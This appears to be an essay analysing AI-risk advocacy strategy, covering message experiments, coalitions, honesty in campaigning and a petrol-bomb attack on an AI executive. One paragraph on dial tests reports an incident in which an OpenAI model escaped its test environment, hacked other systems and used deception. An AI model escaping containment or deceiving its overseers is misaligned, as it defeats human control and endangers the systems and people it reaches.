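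A British trial also found that reading about extinction did little to make people willing to act, but it ranked the other harms differently. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes the trial. In March 2026, the research organisation Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction 14. Job losses may worry people without making them politically active. In the American focus groups, people often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

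Despite these rankings, warnings about extinction may still persuade people to act. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without reading any message, 12% after reading about extinction and 16% after reading about jobs. The extinction message would still add signatures. The American test can't show whether any message increased action, because every group saw one. Its rankings also depend on the three messages used for each theme. One unpopular message about AI therapy lowered the average for mental health.

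Other experiments show that reading about catastrophe can change people's views of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards, the readers thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data are under two explanations, was about 147,000 in favour of a change in their view of AI's effect on society and about 37 in favour of a change in their view of safety testing.

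The articles had no clear effect on whether readers thought humans might lose control of AI, so people could become more negative about AI without accepting the campaigners' central claim. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so some of the change may have come from repeated questioning. They also measured the change within a single session, so some of it may have faded soon afterwards.

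It is unclear whether worry about losing control of AI is growing or shrinking. The forum post reports that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing research by the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at that foundation, describe it as steady at around 60%. The findings probably conflict because the questions differed, since Quinnipiac also found most Americans concerned about AI threatening human survival.

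Some opponents of AI would be hard to recruit because they think it is useless. A reply to *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an essay on a forum about AI risk, describes workers whose managers force them to use tools that don't work. To these workers, a campaigner who says that AI is improving rapidly sounds like their deluded boss. The claim that AI could take over the world also contradicts their reason for being angry about it.

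Existential risk is rarely what opponents of AI care about most, but many of them can be persuaded to take it more seriously.

### Whether a real incident or a different messenger helps

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

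For the second round, in August 2026, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that people needed a real example before they found catastrophe plausible.

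This fits a point that Trippenbach and colleagues make about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that alarmed the public. Its viewers already knew what had happened to Hiroshima, so the film built on a real event. If the comparison holds, opponents who ignore existential risk today might take it seriously after a bad enough AI accident.

The dial tests are weak evidence of how much the incident mattered. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. It also added an acknowledgement that the risks sounded like science fiction. A proper test would change only the incident.

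In a larger experiment, the messenger made little difference. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text, from a scientist or a journalist, that presented AI as good or bad for the environment. The negative texts lowered people's rating of AI's environmental impact by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and raised support for regulating AI companies by about five points on a similar scale. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference about fridges.

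People may see little difference between scientists and journalists. Company executives are different because listeners may think they exaggerate AI's dangers to make their products sound powerful. A campaign would learn more by comparing the same warning from a well-known Republican, a well-known Democrat and someone with no party affiliation.

Campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction. In the first round of dial tests, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore such rules, but most of those men supported a binding international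 agreement.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out nearer harms

Critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, in 2024. They randomly assigned participants to see five news headlines, with opening text, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic.

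In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12, but the smaller one was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so about three would be expected to look significant by chance even if none were true.

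Only the second experiment gave any sign that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. So reading a few headlines about extinction probably doesn't make people care much less about other harms.

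Worries about AI may even reinforce one another, as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, reading that AI was bad for the environment also made people more pessimistic about its effect on humanity, by about ten points on a 200-point scale.

Institutions could still be distracted even if individuals are not. A person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't also spend it on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the claim of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to current harms had held steady or grown alongside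 talk of extinction. But that attention might have grown faster without the talk of extinction, so this finding doesn't fully settle the question.

### Using the anger while it lasts

Some campaigners accept that the anger may pass and want to use it now. They argue that public hostility lets people who already have power act with less risk. Early in the twentieth century, for example, journalists who exposed monopolies made it easier for President Theodore Roosevelt to break them up. Officials will find it easier to investigate an AI company, and employees to reveal its secrets, if the public is likely to approve.

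Hostility also leads companies to make promises. Oil companies advertised their concern for the environment without giving up oil, but the promises gave activists and investors something to hold them to. Finally, anger slows companies down. A council can refuse a permit and a state attorney general can open an investigation, even if Congress does nothing. These campaigners think public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them, which helps anyone who wants AI to slow down. On this view, the cautionary argument may be sound but is irrelevant, because a delay is useful even if the anger behind it soon fades.

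The weakness of this strategy is that friction affects whatever people are angry about, which may not be the most dangerous research. Local opponents have blocked or delayed dozens of data centres, but a company can build elsewhere, or keep its most dangerous research going and cut back on cheaper services. Anger can also backfire. Some supporters of the strategy concede that politicians may respond to fear of AI by trying to develop it before China does, or that companies may become more secretive.

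A more radical proposal is to make AI research itself shameful. Its advocates argue that if people saw the work as evil, talented graduates would choose other careers, investors would leave and suppliers would refuse to deal with AI companies. Laws would then be easier to pass, as they were for chemical weapons after the First World War. Stigma can cross borders and doesn't depend on a legislature, so it might work faster than regulation.

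But stigma could drive away the researchers who are most sensitive to disapproval, including those working on safety, and leave the work to people who don't care what others think. It would also have the least effect in countries where AI is popular, such as China. And the proposal depends on cruelty to individuals, since its advocates expect landlords, friends and even spouses to reject AI researchers.

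### Whether to join other causes

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by the news site Transformer, argues for a broad coalition. A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 against the race to build AI drew at most a couple of hundred people, while far more Americans were worried about jobs, surveillance and their children. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls these "symptoms" of unaccountable companies having too much power, a disease that also includes existential risk. John Sherman, who campaigns about extinction risk, thinks campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination".

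The forum post on extinction messages makes a similar comparison. PauseAI, a group that wants to stop companies developing the most powerful AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania gathered over 1,800 signatures. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march. But the petition succeeded, since the project didn't go ahead.

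The policy commentator Anton Leicht objects that a coalition that takes on every cause will drop existential risk when it has to compromise. Data-centre bans can be popular without being good policy, and a badly run popular movement could lose the trust that experts now have. McCoy replies that Congress will pass some law on AI anyway, and that groups without organised supporters will have no say in it. Existential risk is already near the bottom of the public's list of concerns, so people campaigning on it may have little to lose by joining other causes.

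There are examples of such alliances. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how climate campaigners linked global warming to harms that people could see, such as traffic pollution. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports a joint march in Britain with equal numbers from PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on AI's existing harms. However, Leicht's main concern is what a coalition would give up in negotiations, which joint marches don't settle.

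Other campaigners want to keep AI risk separate from every other political dispute and to recruit trusted people in both parties. If a scientist who warns about AI also attacks one party over immigration, that party's supporters have a reason to stop listening, and AI companies can easily dismiss the warning as partisan. This advice is hard to follow completely, because people guess experts' politics even when the experts don't mention them, and the parties may already disagree about AI rules. But a campaign can at least choose speakers whom conservatives trust for conservative audiences, and avoid demands unrelated to AI.

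This approach conflicts with building a broad coalition only if the other causes appeal to just one party. Protecting children appeals to both parties, while an attack on billionaires may attract more Democrats than Republicans. A campaign's choice of allies therefore affects how much it stands to lose when a different party takes power.

### Whether to persuade officials or the public first

Persuading officials and experts takes fewer people than persuading the public. In Britain, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded over a hundred members of parliament to back AI safety measures publicly, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Officials can also study a technical proposal that is too detailed for a slogan, and their support doesn't depend on keeping the public angry.

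The essay on the state of advocacy argues that trying to persuade researchers and American officials can achieve little more, because those who were open to the argument have already accepted it and the rest won't change their minds. It proposes informing the general public instead, most of whom have never heard the argument. One reply disagrees, pointing out that AI researchers keep revising their views as they see new systems. Officials also lose office, and their replacements may have no obligation to the campaign.

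Another disadvantage of quiet persuasion is that the industry can do it too. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public pays little attention to an issue, organised interests and officials largely decide it. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that backs the AI industry, has reported raising more than $75 million. Few safety groups could raise as much to compete for politicians' private attention.

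*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* also warns against protesting too early. A protest works by showing people with higher thresholds that others agree with them. If hardly anyone has heard the argument, nobody joins, and a small crowd of strangers may put people off the idea. Supporters of PauseAI reply that large protests need groundwork. Others mention a large protest movement in Germany against a railway station. It didn't grow out of small protests about the station, though it could draw on a long tradition of environmental protest. None of this shows whether small protests help or harm a cause.

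### Turning a passing mood into law

If the cautionary argument is right, campaigners should use temporary support to win something that will outlast it. Several laws against nuclear power outlasted the support that produced them. California's privacy law is also a good example. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, campaigners had a strict proposal ready for the ballot, and legislators passed a milder law within a week to keep it off the ballot. Voters strengthened the law two years later, and about twenty other states have since passed similar ones.

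A law can also end up covering more than the harm that led to it. Britain's Online Safety Act followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a teenager whose death a coroner linked partly to online content. The Act gave Ofcom, the existing communications regulator, broad powers over online platforms, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. Over half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but Parliament refused. Campaigners for AI safety could likewise start with a law on children's chatbots and later try to extend it to cover tests of more dangerous systems.

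Such a law may not grow in the direction campaigners want. A regulator staffed by experts in child protection may know nothing about testing AI for hacking or deception, and a law written in anger may define its terms badly. The forum post suggests that the public make an issue impossible to ignore and that experts draft the rules. Campaigners would need those drafts before the next scandal, because attention may fade while the experts are still writing.

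### When the campaign's own party takes office

Suppose a campaign for strict AI rules has 100,000 active supporters, 80,000 of them Democrats and 20,000 Republicans. Nationally, 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans oppose AI. A Democrat then wins the presidency and backs rapid AI development, promising that the profits will pay for health care.

If Democrats respond as strongly as party supporters did in Denmark, their opposition will fall by 15 points, from 60% to 45%. A quarter of Democratic opponents will have changed sides. Republicans might react against the new president, so suppose their opposition rises from 40% to 50%, which is a quarter more opponents than before. With two parties of equal size, national opposition barely moves, from 50% to 47.5%. But if the campaign's membership changes in the same proportions, its new size is

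80,000 × 0.75 + 20,000 × 1.25 = 85,000.

A campaign that began with 50,000 supporters from each party would still have 100,000, because its gains among Republicans would make up for its losses among Democrats.

The one-sided campaign could easily do worse than this. Republicans may not want to join a group that spent the last election helping Democrats, and without them it would have only 80,000 supporters. Its allies in Congress would have to defy their own president. Some Democrats who had worried mainly about Trump's regulators might worry less, even if they didn't share the new president's enthusiasm.

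It could also do better, because people who join a campaign are probably more committed than the average opponent, and those who have lost work to AI have a reason to resist their party's new position. A campaign could test how much its supporters' views depend on the party's position by showing a random half of them a real statement in which a leading Democrat praises AI, then asking all of them how strongly they support the campaign's proposals. If support were much lower among those who saw the statement, the campaign would have good reason to recruit Republicans before the election rather than after.

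### Whether it is right to use beliefs one thinks false

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, objects to groups that survey the public to find whichever messages will turn people against AI. Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. What he calls propaganda is switching to the environment or jobs because those subjects poll better. He compares this with fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged and which led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. (That comparison leaves out the high costs that also stopped reactors.)

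Testing messages isn't dishonest in itself. A doctor may try several true explanations of why a patient should stop smoking and keep using the one that persuades them. A campaigner who sincerely worries about both extinction and jobs can likewise talk mostly about jobs. Ng's objection is stronger against someone who doesn't believe the message, or who uses it to win support for a policy barely related to it.

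A claim about jobs can also be false. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises Blue Rose Research for testing a political advertisement that said "AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years. ITIF found no credible basis for the figure. Testing an advertisement is different from broadcasting it, but a campaign that chooses claims only by how well they persuade will sometimes choose false ones.

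Harder cases arise when a supporter already holds a false belief, like the woman who refuses to use chatbots because she believes each question uses a bathtub of water. A campaigner who repeats her figure, knowing it is wrong, is lying to everyone who hears it. If he says nothing and takes her signature, he hasn't lied, but he is relying on a mistake he could easily correct. He could instead tell her that the figure is far too high, explain that he worries about something else, and ask whether she would still like residents to have a vote on the data centre.

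If a false belief about water were excusable because it seems trivial compared with the risk that AI could kill everyone, the same reasoning would allow an AI company to lie about safety if its managers believed that AI would cure cancer. Campaigners might also be wrong about extinction, and the public can only correct such mistakes if people tell it the truth.

Dishonesty would also weaken the warning that matters most to these campaigners. Most people can't check a prediction about superhuman AI, so they have to judge whether the person making it is reliable. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous. If a campaigner would warn about 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, a warning should raise the listener's estimate to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. If the listener learns that the campaigner spreads any alarming story that persuades people,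 and would warn about 95% of dangerous systems and 60% of safe ones, the same warning should raise the estimate to only 28%.

### The danger that anger turns violent

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, he had written online about existential risk and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. Officers reportedly found a list of other AI executives' home addresses in his bag. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Within two days, police also arrested two people over shots fired at the same house. The two reportedly had no connection with the 20-year-old.

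Many AI risk campaigners condemned the petrol bomb attack, while people on social media with no obvious link to them celebrated it. The danger of violence therefore extends beyond people who fear extinction. But someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone could think an attack is justified if they ignore how likely it is to fail and how much it would discredit peaceful campaigners.

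A movement can be almost entirely peaceful and still produce an attacker. If a million people are angry about AI and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of attacking someone, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. Doubling the number of angry people would raise it to 86%, unless the campaign also made each person less likely to turn violent.

Transformer argues that organised campaigns make violence less likely because they give people something useful to do with their anger, and points out that decades of warnings about climate change haven't led to many attacks on oil executives. One movement is limited evidence, and AI campaigners often describe a danger that is closer and more total. Their language also matters, because a listener who is already thinking about violence might take it literally. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy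 group, parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings emerged in which he had said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.
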